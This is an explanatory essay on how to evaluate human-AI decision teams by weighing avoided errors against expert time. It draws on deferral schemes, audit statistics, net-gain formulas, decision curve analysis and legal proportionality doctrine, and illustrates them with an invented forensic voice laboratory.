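MASAI used a fixed score to decide which scans got a second radiologist. In learned deferral, a model learns from past cases when the AI system's answer should stand and when a person should decide. Training the model requires the AI system's answers, the experts' answers and the correct answers for those cases.

CoDoC, which Dvijotham and colleagues presented in 2023, is an early medical example. It used past cases to learn at which AI confidence scores clinicians were likely to be more accurate than the AI. Ferrario and colleagues cite that study as an example of a human-AI team outperforming the AI system. MASAI used a simpler rule but tested it on patients in a working screening programme.

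If experts had unlimited time, the model could pass on every case in which the expert was less likely to be wrong than the AI system. When their time is fixed, it should first pass on the cases where an hour of work prevents the most errors:

priority = (AI system's chance of error − expert's chance of error) / expert time

This can change which cases experts see. Suppose another laboratory has 100 hours a year for cases that its AI system passes to experts.

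| Invented kind of recording | Cases a year | AI system wrong | Expert wrong | Expert time per case | Errors avoided in 100 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very noisy | 60 | 30% | 20% | 4 hours | 2.5 |
| Unusual microphone | 100 | 12% | 6% | 1 hour | 6 |

The AI system is least reliable on noisy recordings, and a rule based only on its confidence would probably send those to experts first. But experts also struggle with noisy recordings and take much longer on them, so the 100 hours of expert time prevent more errors if spent on the microphone cases. With 340 hours, the laboratory could have experts review both kinds.

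A fixed threshold also makes the workload hard to predict. Kelly and colleagues ran their AI system in the background at two London services in 2023, using a threshold based on scans from 2016. In the first weeks it flagged 11.3% and 12.3% of scans, while the first human readers flagged 3.8% and 5.3%, and the researchers had to reset the threshold. If the system had been in use, arbitrators would have received the extra cases unplanned, and in a busy queue each extra case delays many others.

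An institution can avoid this by passing its experts a fixed number of cases each day, starting with the highest priority. The experts then always have enough time, but on a day with many difficult cases, some that deserve a person's attention won't get it.

Deferral can also make the model's information about the experts out of date. Experts who see only difficult cases may become slower or less accurate than they were on past cases. The institution also stops learning how they would have answered the cases the AI system now handles alone, unless it keeps sending them a random sample of those cases.

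### How many clean audits are enough?

Automatic handling reduces expert involvement further, because experts see only the cases that fall into an audit sample. In the view of Hovda and colleagues, current European guidelines on double reading allow at most one of two radiologists to be replaced, so screening programmes aren't yet free to handle cases automatically.

The audits have to show that the error rate for a type of case is below q†, the threshold at which checking stops being worthwhile. If the true error rate is q, the chance of finding no errors in k random audits is (1 − q)^k. Lijo uses this to calculate how many clean audits are needed for 95% confidence:

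k ≥ ln 20 / −ln(1 − q†) ≈ 3 / q†

A threshold of 5% requires 59 clean audits, 1% requires 299 and 0.1% requires 2,995.

Suppose the invented laboratory wants to stop reviewing cases in which the examiner and the tool agree. Finding an error takes 40 minutes on average, and a missed error takes up 100 hours more than repairing it would have. The threshold q† is then 40 / 6,000 minutes, or 0.67%, so the laboratory needs 448 clean audits before it can stop. If it audits a tenth of its 940 agreed cases each year, this takes almost five years.

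At the laboratory's actual error rate of 1.6% in these cases, the chance of 448 clean audits is less than one in 1,000, so the rule would almost certainly prevent a bad decision. But it can also block a good one, because even if the error rate fell to 0.2%, well below the threshold, the laboratory would have only a 41% chance of finding no errors. If it found one error, it could still pass by completing about 710 audits in total with no further errors.

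The rule assumes that auditors recognise every error. If they recognise only a share s of them, the number of clean audits needed rises to about 3 / (s × q†). Auditors who recognise half of the errors would need about 900 clean audits in this example. If they checked only that the examiner and the tool agreed, s would be zero, and no number of clean audits would be enough.

Clean audits can also go out of date, because a system may behave differently on later cases, as the threshold problem in London shows. A laboratory that took five years to collect its audits would probably have updated its software during that time. It would also have to keep sampling cases after it stopped routine review.

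The audits could use test recordings with known speakers, but 448 comparisons at five hours each would take an examiner 2,240 hours, well over a working year. Norway's screening programme examines 448 women in about half a working day, but then waits up to two years to learn which of them develop an interval cancer.

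## How should these costs enter the evaluation of a decision support system?

A laboratory can reconcile every case, reconcile only the disagreements or not reconcile at all. These options differ in both errors and staff hours, so comparing them requires a common unit. Ferrario and colleagues convert the cost of teamwork into errors and subtract it from the gain in accuracy:

net gain = Δ − λc

- Δ (delta) is the gross gain over the better member working alone.
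- c is the interaction cost, for example in staff hours.
- λ (lambda) is the exchange rate, the smallest reduction in error that the institution requires per unit of cost.

Suppose the invented laboratory will accept at most 50 hours of extra work for each error avoided. This limit is 1/λ, so λ is 1/50, or 0.02 errors per hour. Choosing the limit is a policy decision, and 50 hours is only an illustration.

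Reconciling the 60 disagreements takes 102 hours and avoids five errors. If each hour of work counts as 0.02 errors, the net gain is 5 − 0.02 × 102, or about three errors. Reconciling all 1,000 cases takes 1,700 hours and avoids the same five errors, so the net gain is 5 − 0.02 × 1,700, or −29 errors. Reconciling every case would have to avoid more than 34 errors to be worthwhile.

Ferrario and colleagues call complementarity efficient when the net gain is positive, which is the same as requiring that

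Δ / c > λ

Reconciling the disagreements avoids 0.049 errors per hour, more than the required 0.02. Reconciling every case avoids only 0.003.

### Counting errors and hours in the same way

The formula works only if errors and costs are both totals or both averages per case. Ferrario and colleagues define c as the resources spent over a whole set of cases, but many measures of error are averages. In the invented laboratory, the average gain is 0.005 errors per case. Dividing it by the total of 102 hours gives 0.00005, which makes reconciliation look far less worthwhile than it is. If the laboratory handled twice as many cases, this result would halve, even though the gain and the time per case had not changed. Dividing 0.005 by the average of 0.102 hours per case gives 0.049, the same as dividing the total of five errors by 102 hours.

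The cost also has to be measured against the same alternative as the gain. Counting all the team's hours would include work the laboratory would have done anyway. The table below uses the invented figures from earlier sections to show how much the alternative matters. In each row, the laboratory switches to a process in which the examiner and the tool both assess every case and the 60 disagreements are reconciled.

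| What the laboratory would do otherwise | Errors avoided | Extra hours | Hours per avoided error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report the tool's result, with the examiner's comparison already on file | 5 | 102 | 20 |
| Report the tool's result and have no examiner compare the voices | 5 | 5,102 | 1,020 |
| Report the examiner's conclusion and have no tool | 15 | 412 | 27 |

The second row adds 1,000 comparisons of five hours each. The third adds 250 hours a year for validating and maintaining the tool and 60 for defending the software in court, but leaves out the time spent running the tool. The team is identical in all three rows, yet the time spent per avoided error varies fiftyfold.

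The best alternative may also be a different way of working together. The gross gain doesn't cover this, because it compares the team only with each member working alone. In the British model of breast screening, for example, two radiologists with AI cost about eight times as much per year of healthy life gained when compared with one radiologist with AI as when compared with two radiologists without it.

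An average can hide this problem. Suppose the invented laboratory rechecked the cases in which its examiner and tool agree, and this uncovered three of their 15 shared errors. Reconciling every case would then avoid eight errors in 1,700 hours, an average of about 213 hours each. A laboratory willing to spend 250 hours per error might approve that plan. But reconciling only the disagreements would avoid five of the eight errors in 102 hours. The other three would take 1,598 hours, or about 533 each, so the laboratory should reconcile only the disagreements.

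### When teamwork saves time but misses errors

Ferrario and colleagues define the net gain only for teams that are more accurate than either member alone. This excludes many systems that institutions buy mainly to save time. It would also exclude a change the invented laboratory could make. If the laboratory stopped verifying every case blind and sent only the disagreements to a second examiner, it would save 4,598 hours a year but might let five more errors through.

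The subtraction still gives a sensible answer if the laboratory compares the two procedures directly and allows negative numbers. The change adds 5 errors and saves 4,598 hours. If preventing one error is worth 50 hours, each hour saved is worth 0.02 errors, so the net gain is −5 + 0.02 × 4,598, or about 87 errors. The ratio gives the wrong answer. Dividing −5 errors by −4,598 hours gives about 0.001, which is below 0.02 and seems to rule the change out, but dividing by a negative number reverses the inequality. An evaluation that includes time-saving systems should therefore use the subtraction.

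Lijo offers a measure that covers these systems and doesn't require anyone to choose a price beforehand. The break-even error cost is the price of one error, in minutes, at which using the AI system neither gains nor loses:

break-even error cost = minutes saved per task / additional escaped errors per task

Suppose an AI system saves 18 minutes per task but lets through three more errors per 100 tasks. It breaks even if each additional error takes 18 / 0.03 = 600 minutes, or ten hours, to deal with, and is worth using if errors take less time than that.

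If a system is slower but more accurate, the numerator and denominator are both negative, and their ratio is the extra time spent per avoided error. Such a system is worthwhile only if an error costs more than the break-even amount.

| | Fewer escaped errors | More escaped errors |
|---|---|---|
| Takes less time | Use it | Use it if an error costs less than the break-even amount |
| Takes more time | Use it if an error costs more than the break-even amount | Don't use it |

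If the number of errors stays the same, only the time matters. For example, Lijo had a small AI model, Claude Haiku 5.5, draft 20 financial briefs for a larger one, Claude Sonnet 5.5, to review, and compared this with having the larger model write the briefs alone. Neither method let an error through, but drafting and review cost 2.2 times as much and took 3.2 times as long. No monetary value placed on an error would have justified the extra step on those briefs, although a sample of 20 could easily have missed a rare benefit.

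For the invented laboratory, the break-even error cost of reconciling the disagreements is 102 / 5, or about 20 hours per error. Reconciliation is worthwhile if the time the institution is willing to spend to avoid one error, 1/λ, is above this. This is Ferrario and colleagues' condition, Δ/c > λ, with both sides inverted. The notation can be confusing because Lijo writes the break-even error cost as λ*, in minutes per error, whereas λ in the net gain is in errors per minute. Researchers can calculate λ* from a study's results, but the institution has to decide on λ.

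### What a wrong answer had to cost the consultants

The experiment in which management consultants became faster but less accurate with GPT-4 shows how the calculation works on real data. In *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues (2026) asked the consultants which of a company's brands had the most growth potential. The correct answer depended on details in the interview notes, although the spreadsheet alone seemed sufficient.

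| Help given | Minutes saved | Additional wrong answers | Break-even error cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 and an introduction to prompting | 11.5 | 24.5 per 100 | 47 minutes |
| GPT-4 only | 6.8 | 13.9 per 100 | 49 minutes |

GPT-4 was therefore worth using on this task only if someone could catch and correct a wrong answer in less than about 48 minutes of a consultant's time. The whole task took less than 38 minutes without AI. A wrong recommendation that reached a client would almost certainly do more harm than the loss of 48 minutes of a consultant's time.

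The agreement between the two rows makes the result look more precise than it is. When Dell'Acqua and colleagues adjusted for the consultants' backgrounds and their speed on an earlier task, the time saved by the group that had GPT-4 without the introduction fell to 4.7 minutes, which lowers the break-even error cost to about 32 minutes. In the group with the introduction, the 95% confidence interval for additional wrong answers runs from about 14 to 35 per 100. Even if that group's time saving were known exactly, its break-even error cost could be from 33 to 83 minutes.

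AI assistance may also have made wrong answers harder to catch. Graders who didn't know the correct answer scored the recommendations for coherence and persuasiveness on a ten-point scale. Wrong recommendations written with GPT-4 scored about 1.4 to 1.8 points higher than wrong ones written without it, after the same kind of adjustment. An institution that estimates the cost of an error from its past experience of human errors could therefore set the estimate too low.

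These figures don't apply to current AI systems. The study first circulated in September 2023, according to Harvard Business School's *What a Landmark AI Study Tells Us About When to Trust* (2026), and newer models are far more capable than GPT-4. Even with GPT-4, consultants were faster and produced better work on 18 other tasks, so they didn't have to trade speed for quality.

Few other studies allow this calculation. The trial of physicians with GPT-4, for example, reported scores rather than errors.

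### How uncertain is the cost per avoided error?

In the invented laboratory, reconciling every case takes 340 hours per avoided error, while reconciling only the disagreements takes about 20. The difference is large enough to remain under almost any change in the assumptions, as long as rechecking agreed cases rarely uncovers an error. The 20-hour figure itself is much less certain.

The next table varies how many errors reconciliation avoids and how often reconciled cases lead to a challenge in court. It assumes that reconciliation doesn't itself affect the number of challenges. Each reconciled case still takes 90 minutes of analysis and documentation, and a challenge still adds four hours.

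| Errors avoided a year | 1% of cases challenged | 5% challenged | 20% challenged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 hours per error | 10 hours | 14 hours |
| 5 | 18 hours | 20 hours | 28 hours |
| 2 | 46 hours | 51 hours | 69 hours |
| 1 | 92 hours | 102 hours | 138 hours |

Raising the challenge rate from 1% to 20% increases the hours spent per avoided error by about 50%. Avoiding one error instead of ten makes that figure ten times as high. If reconciliation raised the challenge rate from 5% to 8%, as in the earlier example, the time needed would rise from 20 to 25 hours. The laboratory should therefore put most of its effort into finding out how many errors it avoids.

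That number is also the hardest to measure. In the example, the examiner overrules the tool 15 times and is right ten times. Even if the laboratory learned the true answer in every case, 15 decisions would be weak evidence of how good she is at overruling the tool. Her long-run success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 38% to 88%. At 15 such decisions a year, she would make three or four more errors than the tool alone at the lower rate, and 11 or 12 fewer at the higher rate. Reconciliation could therefore take as little as nine hours per avoided error, or it could add errors.

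A cost per avoided error is unreliable when the gain is small, because dividing by a number close to zero gives an enormous result. *A simplified MyProstateScore2.0 for high-grade prostate cancer*, for example, compares a test that measures 18 genes with a cheaper version that measures seven. The larger test is slightly more accurate, and finding one additional cancer with it takes at least 229 tests. But that number ranged from 126 to 1,369 with small differences in how the researchers prepared the data, which changed the results by only 1–2%.

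The net gain doesn't have this problem, because calculating it doesn't require dividing by the accuracy gain. If avoiding an error is worth 50 hours, the laboratory's best estimate is a net benefit of 148 hours a year (5 × 50 − 102). The plausible range runs from a loss of about 280 hours to a benefit of about 470. Readers can see from this range that the laboratory doesn't know whether reconciliation is worthwhile, which they couldn't see from "20 hours per avoided error".

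It may be easier to ask how large the gain would have to be to justify the costs. At the same price, 102 hours of work would have to prevent just over two errors a year. Experienced examiners may be able to judge whether that is realistic, even if nobody can say whether the true number is three or seven.

How certain the laboratory needs to be depends on what it does now. In *Extensions to decision curve analysis*, Vickers, Cronin and colleagues (2008) argue that clinicians may reasonably want stronger evidence before they change an accepted practice. They contrast this with the view that a decision-maker should choose whichever option is most likely to give the best outcome, even if the probability is only 51%. By their reasoning, a laboratory that already reports its tool's results should be more cautious about adding reconciliation than one designing its procedures from scratch.

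### Weighing different kinds of error

So far, every error has counted the same, but wrongly linking a suspect to a call may be much worse than missing a true match. Medical researchers often use decision curve analysis to handle the same problem with unnecessary treatment and missed disease.

Vickers, Van Calster and Steyerberg (2016), in *Net benefit approaches to the evaluation of prediction models*, explain the method with 100 men whose blood tests suggest possible prostate cancer. Biopsies on all 100 would find an aggressive tumour in 25 men and be unnecessary for the other 75. If doctors used a new blood marker to decide whom to biopsy, they would find 22 of the tumours and do 50 unnecessary biopsies. The marker avoids 25 unnecessary biopsies but misses three cancers.

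Whether this is a good exchange depends on how many biopsies a doctor would do to find one cancer. A doctor who would do at most ten accepts nine unnecessary biopsies for each cancer, and so treats an unnecessary biopsy as one ninth as bad as a missed cancer. The net benefit is then:

net benefit = share of patients with a cancer found − (share with an unnecessary biopsy × exchange rate)

| Most biopsies a doctor would do to find one cancer | Exchange rate | Net benefit of biopsy for everyone | Net benefit of using the marker |
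|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1/19 | 21.1% | 19.4% |
| 10 | 1/9 | 16.7% | 16.4% |
| 5 | 1/4 | 6.25% | 9.5% |

A decision curve plots the net benefit over a range of exchange rates, so readers with different priorities can see which option is better for them. Here the marker is better only for doctors who would do no more than about nine biopsies to find one cancer.

The method can also include the burden of the test. Vickers and colleagues suggest asking how many tests a doctor would be willing to do to find one cancer if the test were perfect. For a magnetic resonance scan, the answer might be 30, so they subtract 1/30, or 3.3 percentage points, from the net benefit. If the marker in the table required such a scan, its net benefit in the bottom row would fall from 9.5% to 6.2%, slightly below that of giving everyone a biopsy.

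This penalty is the λc term in the net gain, with λ set at 1/30 of a cancer per scan and c at one scan per patient. A forensic laboratory could make the same calculation with hours of expert time instead of scans. But evaluations can easily omit the penalty. For example, the net benefit formula in *Integrating Clinical Priorities into the Technical Validation of Machine Learning Classifiers*, which tests software that screens for opioid misuse, includes correct and false alarms but not staff time.

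The exchange rate can also apply to the treatment that follows a test. *Guiding treatment decisions in early breast cancer* compares genetic tests that help doctors decide who needs chemotherapy. It subtracts 0.05 for each treatment from the number of prevented events, assuming that treating 20 people is worthwhile if it prevents one event.

Whether a forensic team does better than its tool alone can depend on how much weight each kind of error gets. Suppose the invented laboratory's tool makes 10 false matches and 30 missed matches in 1,000 cases, while the team makes 14 false matches and 21 missed ones. The team makes five fewer errors in total. But if a false match is five times as bad as a missed one, the tool's weighted total is 80 and the team's is 91. The team is worse whenever a false match counts for more than 2.25 missed ones, even if its work takes no extra time. A laboratory should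 therefore report the two kinds of error separately.

### Paying for another opinion only when it is needed

Health economists usually compare procedures with an incremental cost-effectiveness ratio, which is the difference in cost divided by the difference in health. Lijo's break-even error cost is the same ratio with minutes in place of money and errors in place of health. Economists compare the ratio with the most that a health service will pay for a year of healthy life. They often write this limit as λ too, but it corresponds to 1/λ in the net gain.

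*Determining the Optimal Sequence of Multiple Tests* (Böttcher and Felder, 2025) extends this reasoning to several tests in a row. It calculates the incremental net benefit of a test as the value of its information minus its cost and any harm it causes. However accurate the test is, its information has value only if it can change what the doctor does.

One procedure resembles reconciling only the disagreements. The doctor orders two tests, follows the results if they agree, and orders a third test only if they conflict. The expected cost of the third test is its price multiplied by the probability of a conflict.

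Böttcher and Felder assume that the tests make their mistakes independently, but acknowledge that the results may be correlated in practice. If the invented laboratory, whose examiner and tool share many of their errors, made the same assumption, it would expect 86 disagreements per 1,000 cases instead of 60. It would therefore overestimate both how much reconciliation it had to do and how many errors reconciliation could correct.

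### What lawyers' document reviews add

Lawyers deal with costs differently when they search large document collections for evidence. In a civil case, one side may have to hand over the relevant documents from hundreds of thousands of emails. In technology-assisted review, lawyers label some documents as relevant or irrelevant, and software learns from the labels which ones to show them next. The two sides may agree that the search must find at least 80% of the relevant documents.

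*On Minimizing Cost in Legal Document Review Workflows* (Yang, Lewis and Frieder, 2021) models the cost of such a review. The model can use four different prices per document, depending on whether the document is relevant and whether people read it to train the software or only to complete the review. If the lawyers stop training before they reach the agreed target of finding 80% of the relevant documents, the model adds the minimum cost of reaching it. The model doesn't need a price for missed documents because the review has to meet that target.

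Senior lawyers who train the software may charge up to $1,000 an hour, while lawyers on temporary contracts who review the remaining documents may charge $40. Yang and colleagues simulated reviews of news articles and of emails to and from former Florida governor Jeb Bush. When every document cost the same to read, the cheapest method was usually to keep training the software until the review was finished.

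When training cost ten times as much per document as later review, stopping training early was usually better. In one simulated review, the lawyers could stop after nine batches of 200 documents instead of 20 and reduce the total cost by 41%. These figures imply that stopping early meant reading about 5,600 more documents at the lower price, and almost twice as many documents altogether. Counting only documents or hours would therefore have made the more expensive method look better.

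An evaluation of a human-AI team should likewise record whose time the team uses. Suppose an assistant in the invented laboratory could take over 20 of the 50 minutes of extra documentation, and the laboratory values an assistant's hour at a fifth of an examiner's. The total time worked would stay the same, but a reconciled case would take the equivalent of 86 minutes of examiner time instead of 102, because the assistant's 20 minutes would count as 4.

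A maximum error rate is easier to agree on than a value for each error avoided, but it can lead to odd decisions near the limit. If the invented laboratory allowed 40 errors per 1,000 cases, it could report the tool's results without reconciling any disagreements. If it allowed only 36, it would have to reconcile them whether that took 100 hours or 10,000. By choosing a limit, the laboratory would unknowingly put a value on avoiding errors.

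Checking that a review has met its target also costs money. *Certifying One-Phase Technology-Assisted Reviews* (2021) shows that lawyers who check a larger random sample can stop the review closer to the cheapest point, but reading the sample raises the total cost. Yang and colleagues add that supporters of one method often count this sampling cost against a rival method, although their own would need a similar sample to offer the same guarantee. A laboratory makes a similarly unfair comparison if it validates its human-AI team thoroughly and then compares the cost with that of a barely tested tool.

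### What a study should measure

Before a study begins, the researchers should write down the exact procedure the team will follow and what the institution would do otherwise. They then need to measure the errors of the expert alone, the AI system alone and the team, along with the costs of the team and of the best alternative. The table lists the main measurements with invented figures.

| What to measure | How to measure it | Invented laboratory |
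|---|---|---|
| Errors, by type | Auditors check finished work without knowing who or what produced it | Examiner 50, tool 40, team 35 per 1,000 cases |
| Analysis time | Record when work starts and ends under both procedures, including colleagues' reviews | 40 extra minutes per reconciled case |
| Documentation time | Record it separately from analysis | 50 extra minutes per reconciled case |
| Testimony time | Follow cases until they close, and record document requests, preparation, waiting and appearances | 4 extra hours in 5% of reconciled cases |
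| Effects on other cases | Compare waiting times and backlogs under both procedures | Average case takes 58 hours instead of 53 for an examiner at 85% utilisation |
| Price of an error | State the figure, who chose it, how and when they will review it | 50 hours, for illustration |

Researchers have to time the work under both procedures, because people misjudge how much time AI saves them. They should also say which average they report. To plan staffing, an institution needs to know the change in total hours, which can differ from the change in time spent on a typical task if AI helps more with long tasks than with short ones. Lijo recommends reporting the AI system's running costs in money, separately from the hours, because the value of an hour differs between institutions.

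Auditors should check the finished work from both procedures, because the time count already includes errors that a reviewer corrects before the report leaves the laboratory. Auditors can miss errors too. If they miss half under both procedures, the invented laboratory's gain will appear to be 2.5 errors instead of five, and the time spent per avoided error will appear to be 41 hours instead of 20. The problem is more serious if they are better at spotting one procedure's errors. For example, they may notice a missing explanation in an examiner's notes more easily than a wrong likelihood ratio from a tool, which would make the tool look better than it is.

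Such studies need many tasks and many experts. Lijo calculates that METR's first experiment, with 246 tasks, could reliably detect a change in time only if it was about 25% or more. Detecting a 10% change would take about 1,350 tasks and correspondingly more developers. Ordinary statistical methods also overstate certainty when a few people each do many tasks. In Lijo's simulations with 16 workers, 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only 88% of the time.

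Ferrario and colleagues propose that institutions report the gross gain, the cost, the net gain and λ together. A reader who disagrees with the chosen λ can then redo the calculation. *Clinical utility and cost modelling of the phi test to triage referrals*, a study of a blood test for prostate cancer, makes this easier by giving the net benefit for a range of exchange rates alongside the cost per cancer detected. Ferrario and colleagues also ask for results from different periods and for different groups of people, because a gain may disappear after a software update, and an average improvement can hide more errors for some groups. For a voice laboratory, these groups might be speakers of different languages.

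Waiting time should be recorded separately from working time. An hour that a case spends in a queue isn't an hour of anyone's work, so adding the two would give a meaningless total. If a laboratory values an examiner's hour by the casework she could have done instead, it has already included the cases she didn't finish, and adding them separately would count the same loss twice.

A forensic laboratory can't get all of these measurements from the same cases. It needs test recordings to count errors, but courts don't summon examiners to defend test comparisons, so the laboratory has to measure testimony in real cases.

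The cost of testimony takes a long time to measure because challenges are rare. To have an 80% chance of detecting that reconciliation raises the challenge rate from 5% to 8%, a study would need about 1,060 reconciled cases and the same number of comparison cases. At 60 reconciled cases a year, the hypothetical laboratory would need almost 18 years to collect enough of them. Twenty laboratories of that size could do it in about a year if they defined challenges and recorded hours in the same way, but they would then have to wait for the cases to reach court.

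## Who should decide what an avoided error is worth?

The invented laboratory will spend at most 50 hours to avoid one error, but it did not derive this limit from its data. Another laboratory with the same staff and tool could choose 10 hours or 500. Ferrario and colleagues accept that institutions may reasonably differ, but ask each one to explain how it chose its exchange rate λ and how often it will review it.

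### Three ways to set the exchange rate

An institution may already have a policy that implies a λ. For example, if a laboratory allows an extra hour of expert review only when it avoids at least 0.02 errors on average, λ is 0.02 errors per hour, so the laboratory will spend up to 50 hours of review to avoid one error. Inferring λ from such a policy is the simplest of the three methods Ferrario and colleagues propose, but someone still had to choose the number in the policy.

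An institution without such a policy can borrow a value from a field that has already set one. In the British model of breast screening, a year of healthy life is worth up to £20,000 and a radiologist costs about £90 an hour. Suppose a missed cancer takes an average of 0.9 years of healthy life from a patient (an invented figure). At £20,000 a year, avoiding one is worth £18,000, or 200 hours of a radiologist's time, so λ is 0.005 errors per hour. For forensic work, Ferrario and colleagues suggest borrowing from methods that weigh a delayed investigation against stronger evidence, but they give no figures.

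The third method is structured deliberation, in which experts, affected people and oversight bodies discuss how many hours an avoided error is worth and record their reasons. Suppose the invented laboratory's examiners would spend up to 30 hours to avoid an error, prosecutors up to 60 and defence lawyers up to 400. They can agree on some procedures without agreeing on a figure. Reconciling the cases where examiner and AI disagree takes about 20 hours per avoided error, so all three groups would accept it. Rechecking the cases where they agree would take about 533 hours per avoided error even if it uncovered three shared mistakes, so all three would reject it. The groups would need to settle their differences only over a procedure that took between 30 and 400 hours per avoided error.

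### Would a hospital spend less to avoid an error?

Ferrario and colleagues write that λ may be higher in high-risk institutions such as hospitals, where time spent working with the AI system counts for more, and lower in training or other low-stakes settings. This seems backwards, because a higher λ means that an institution would spend less time to avoid an error. A hospital with a λ of 0.1 would spend at most 10 hours per avoided error, while a training programme with a λ of 0.01 would spend up to 100.

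The exchange rate depends on two things:

λ = value of an expert's hour / harm done by an error

λ is higher when experts are scarce, because each hour of their time is worth more elsewhere, and lower when the stakes are high, because each error does more harm. The figures in the table are invented.

| Institution | Value of an expert's hour | Harm done by an error | λ (errors per hour) | Most hours to spend per error |
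|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enough experts, moderate stakes | £100 | £5,000 | 0.02 | 50 |
| Scarce experts, moderate stakes | £400 | £5,000 | 0.08 | 12.5 |
| Enough experts, high stakes | £100 | £50,000 | 0.002 | 500 |
| Scarce experts, high stakes | £400 | £50,000 | 0.008 | 125 |

On these figures, a hospital with scarce experts and high stakes should spend more to avoid an error than an institution with neither. Ferrario and colleagues' remark is right only if scarcity raises the value of an expert's hour by a larger factor than high stakes raise the harm from an error.

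An expert's hour is worth whatever she would otherwise have done with it. If a radiologist prevents one missed cancer for every ten hours she spends reading new scans, an extra review of old scans is worthwhile only if it prevents at least one in the same time. A more serious illness makes both uses of her time more valuable, so it doesn't change the comparison. A busy institution can therefore partly measure λ instead of choosing it, by estimating how many similar errors its experts could avoid with an hour of other work.

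### How courts weigh accuracy against burden

American law has made similar comparisons for decades, usually without numbers. In 1972 the government stopped paying disability benefits to a man named Eldridge after a state agency decided that he had recovered. He could have had a hearing afterwards, but he argued that the Constitution entitled him to one before the payments stopped. The Supreme Court disagreed in *Mathews v. Eldridge*, reprinted in the Social Security Administration's *SSR 76-23c* (1976). It weighed three factors:

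- the private interest at stake
- the risk of a wrong decision under the existing procedure, and the probable value of extra safeguards
- the government's interest, including the money and administrative work that the safeguards would require

The Court expected a hearing to add little, because these decisions usually depended on medical reports, and recipients could already read their files and respond in writing. It recognised that a wrong decision could cause serious hardship, partly because a final ruling could take more than a year. Cost alone could not decide the matter, but at some point it could outweigh the benefit of another safeguard. The Court added that money spent on people who probably didn't qualify might "come out of the pockets of the deserving".

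The value of extra safeguards corresponds roughly to the gross gain, and the burden on the government to the interaction cost. The Court also judged the procedure by how it worked in most cases, much as the net gain is based on totals or averages. But the Court never said how much accuracy would justify a given burden. Even the error rate was in dispute. Officials had reversed between 3.3% and 58.6% of decisions, depending on which ones the parties counted.

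The test applies to administrative decisions, so it is only an analogy for a crime laboratory. It suggests that a laboratory should spend more on accuracy than a benefits office should, because nobody can give back time spent in prison, whereas the government could repay Eldridge any benefits it had wrongly withheld.

Civil courts make a similar judgement about discovery, in which each side obtains information from the other before trial. Under *Proposed Amendments to the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure*, a request must be proportional to the needs of the case. The court considers the importance of the issues, the amount of money in dispute, each side's access to the information, their resources, how much the information would help, and whether the burden outweighs the likely benefit. In its explanatory note, the committee cautions that money is only one factor, because a case about free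 speech or employment may matter far more than the sum involved suggests.

These amendments took effect in December 2015, after the committee had received more than 2,000 comments, according to the Duke Law Center for Judicial Studies' *Guidelines and Practices for Implementing the 2015 Discovery Amendments to Achieve Proportionality* (2015). Some commenters complained that the factors were ambiguous. The Bolch Judicial Institute's *Guidelines and Best Practices for Implementing the 2015 Discovery Amendments Concerning Proportionality* confirms that there is no fixed ratio of burden to benefit. Each side supplies the facts it knows best, and a judge then decides. The party that would have to produce the documents usually has to show how much work this would take, and the party that wants them has to explain how they would help.

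A laboratory could divide the task in the same way. Its staff know how many hours a review takes, while defendants, victims and courts know more about what happens after an error.

### What is accuracy worth to a court?

The legal economist Louis Kaplow analysed this question in *The Value of Accuracy in Adjudication* (1994) and *Information and the Aim of Adjudication* (2015). He argues that accuracy has no natural unit, so its value depends on its consequences. Counting errors isn't enough, because a legal system could avoid every error by hearing no cases, as could a laboratory by refusing all work.

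Kaplow's simplest example is an agency that decides whether to allow a proposed activity, such as a merger or a new drug. If the agency becomes more accurate, it will block some harmful activities that it would otherwise have allowed and allow some harmless ones that it would otherwise have blocked. Each change has its own value. The agency should add up these benefits, subtract the harm from any new mistakes and compare the result with the cost of the added accuracy.

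A forensic laboratory would therefore need to set separate values for avoiding a false match and avoiding a missed one. As the earlier example showed, the relative size of these values can determine whether a team does better than its tool.

Greater accuracy sometimes has no effect on behaviour. Careless drivers may know roughly how much harm accidents cause, but they can't predict whom they will hit or what that person earns. They won't drive any differently if courts spend more to measure each victim's exact losses, although more exact compensation may still benefit victims. Similarly, an examiner who spends a day deciding between likelihood ratios of 900 and 1,000 wastes that time if every judge and lawyer would treat the two the same way.

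Most of Kaplow's analysis assumes that the law should maximise social welfare. He also considers whether accurate decisions make courts more legitimate and whether people value the truth for its own sake. A laboratory that counts only errors and hours would leave out both considerations.

### Can staff hours be weighed against a wrongful conviction?

A laboratory with limited staff has to stop checking at some point, and where it stops implies how many staff hours it treats an avoided error as worth. If the invented laboratory reconciles disagreements at 20 hours per avoided error but won't recheck agreed cases at 533, it values an avoided error at between 20 and 533 hours. The most basic objection to λ is that no number of staff hours is equivalent to years in prison for a crime someone didn't commit, but refusing to name a figure would only make the laboratory's implied valuation harder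 to see.

This reply shows that the laboratory can't avoid the choice, but not that freedom and working time have a common measure. When a rescue service ends a search after a week, it has decided that its crews can probably save more people elsewhere, not that the missing person's life is worth a week of work. The exchange rate is likewise easier to defend as a rule for using scarce hours than as a statement of what freedom is worth.

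Most wrong comparisons don't lead to a wrongful conviction, because courts also have other evidence. Suppose one false match in 50 contributes to a wrongful conviction, and a laboratory would spend up to 500 hours to avoid a false match. It would then be willing to spend 25,000 hours, almost 15 years of one examiner's work, to prevent one wrongful conviction, which may make the 500-hour limit seem less callous.

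Some protections may still belong outside the calculation. In *Mathews*, the Supreme Court said that the essence of due process is notice of the case and an opportunity to answer it. A laboratory could similarly require its staff to disclose every result and to use the tool only under validated conditions, however many hours this takes. It would then use λ only to choose between procedures that meet these requirements.

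A harder objection is that a laboratory saves time by skipping a review, while a suspect or a victim bears the consequences of any mistake. Managers who face a growing backlog therefore have a reason to undervalue avoiding an error.

The usual answer is that delay also harms people, such as innocent suspects who spend months under supervision while they wait for results. In a busy laboratory, hours saved on one case go to others. If the invented laboratory stopped reconciling disagreements, it would save 102 hours, enough for about 13 more cases at eight hours each. The people who decide what an avoided error is worth could then choose between five fewer errors and 13 more completed cases, which is easier to judge than an abstract value in hours. But this answer fails if the laboratory's funder responds by cutting staff, so a laboratory that relies on this answer should report what it did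 with the saved time.

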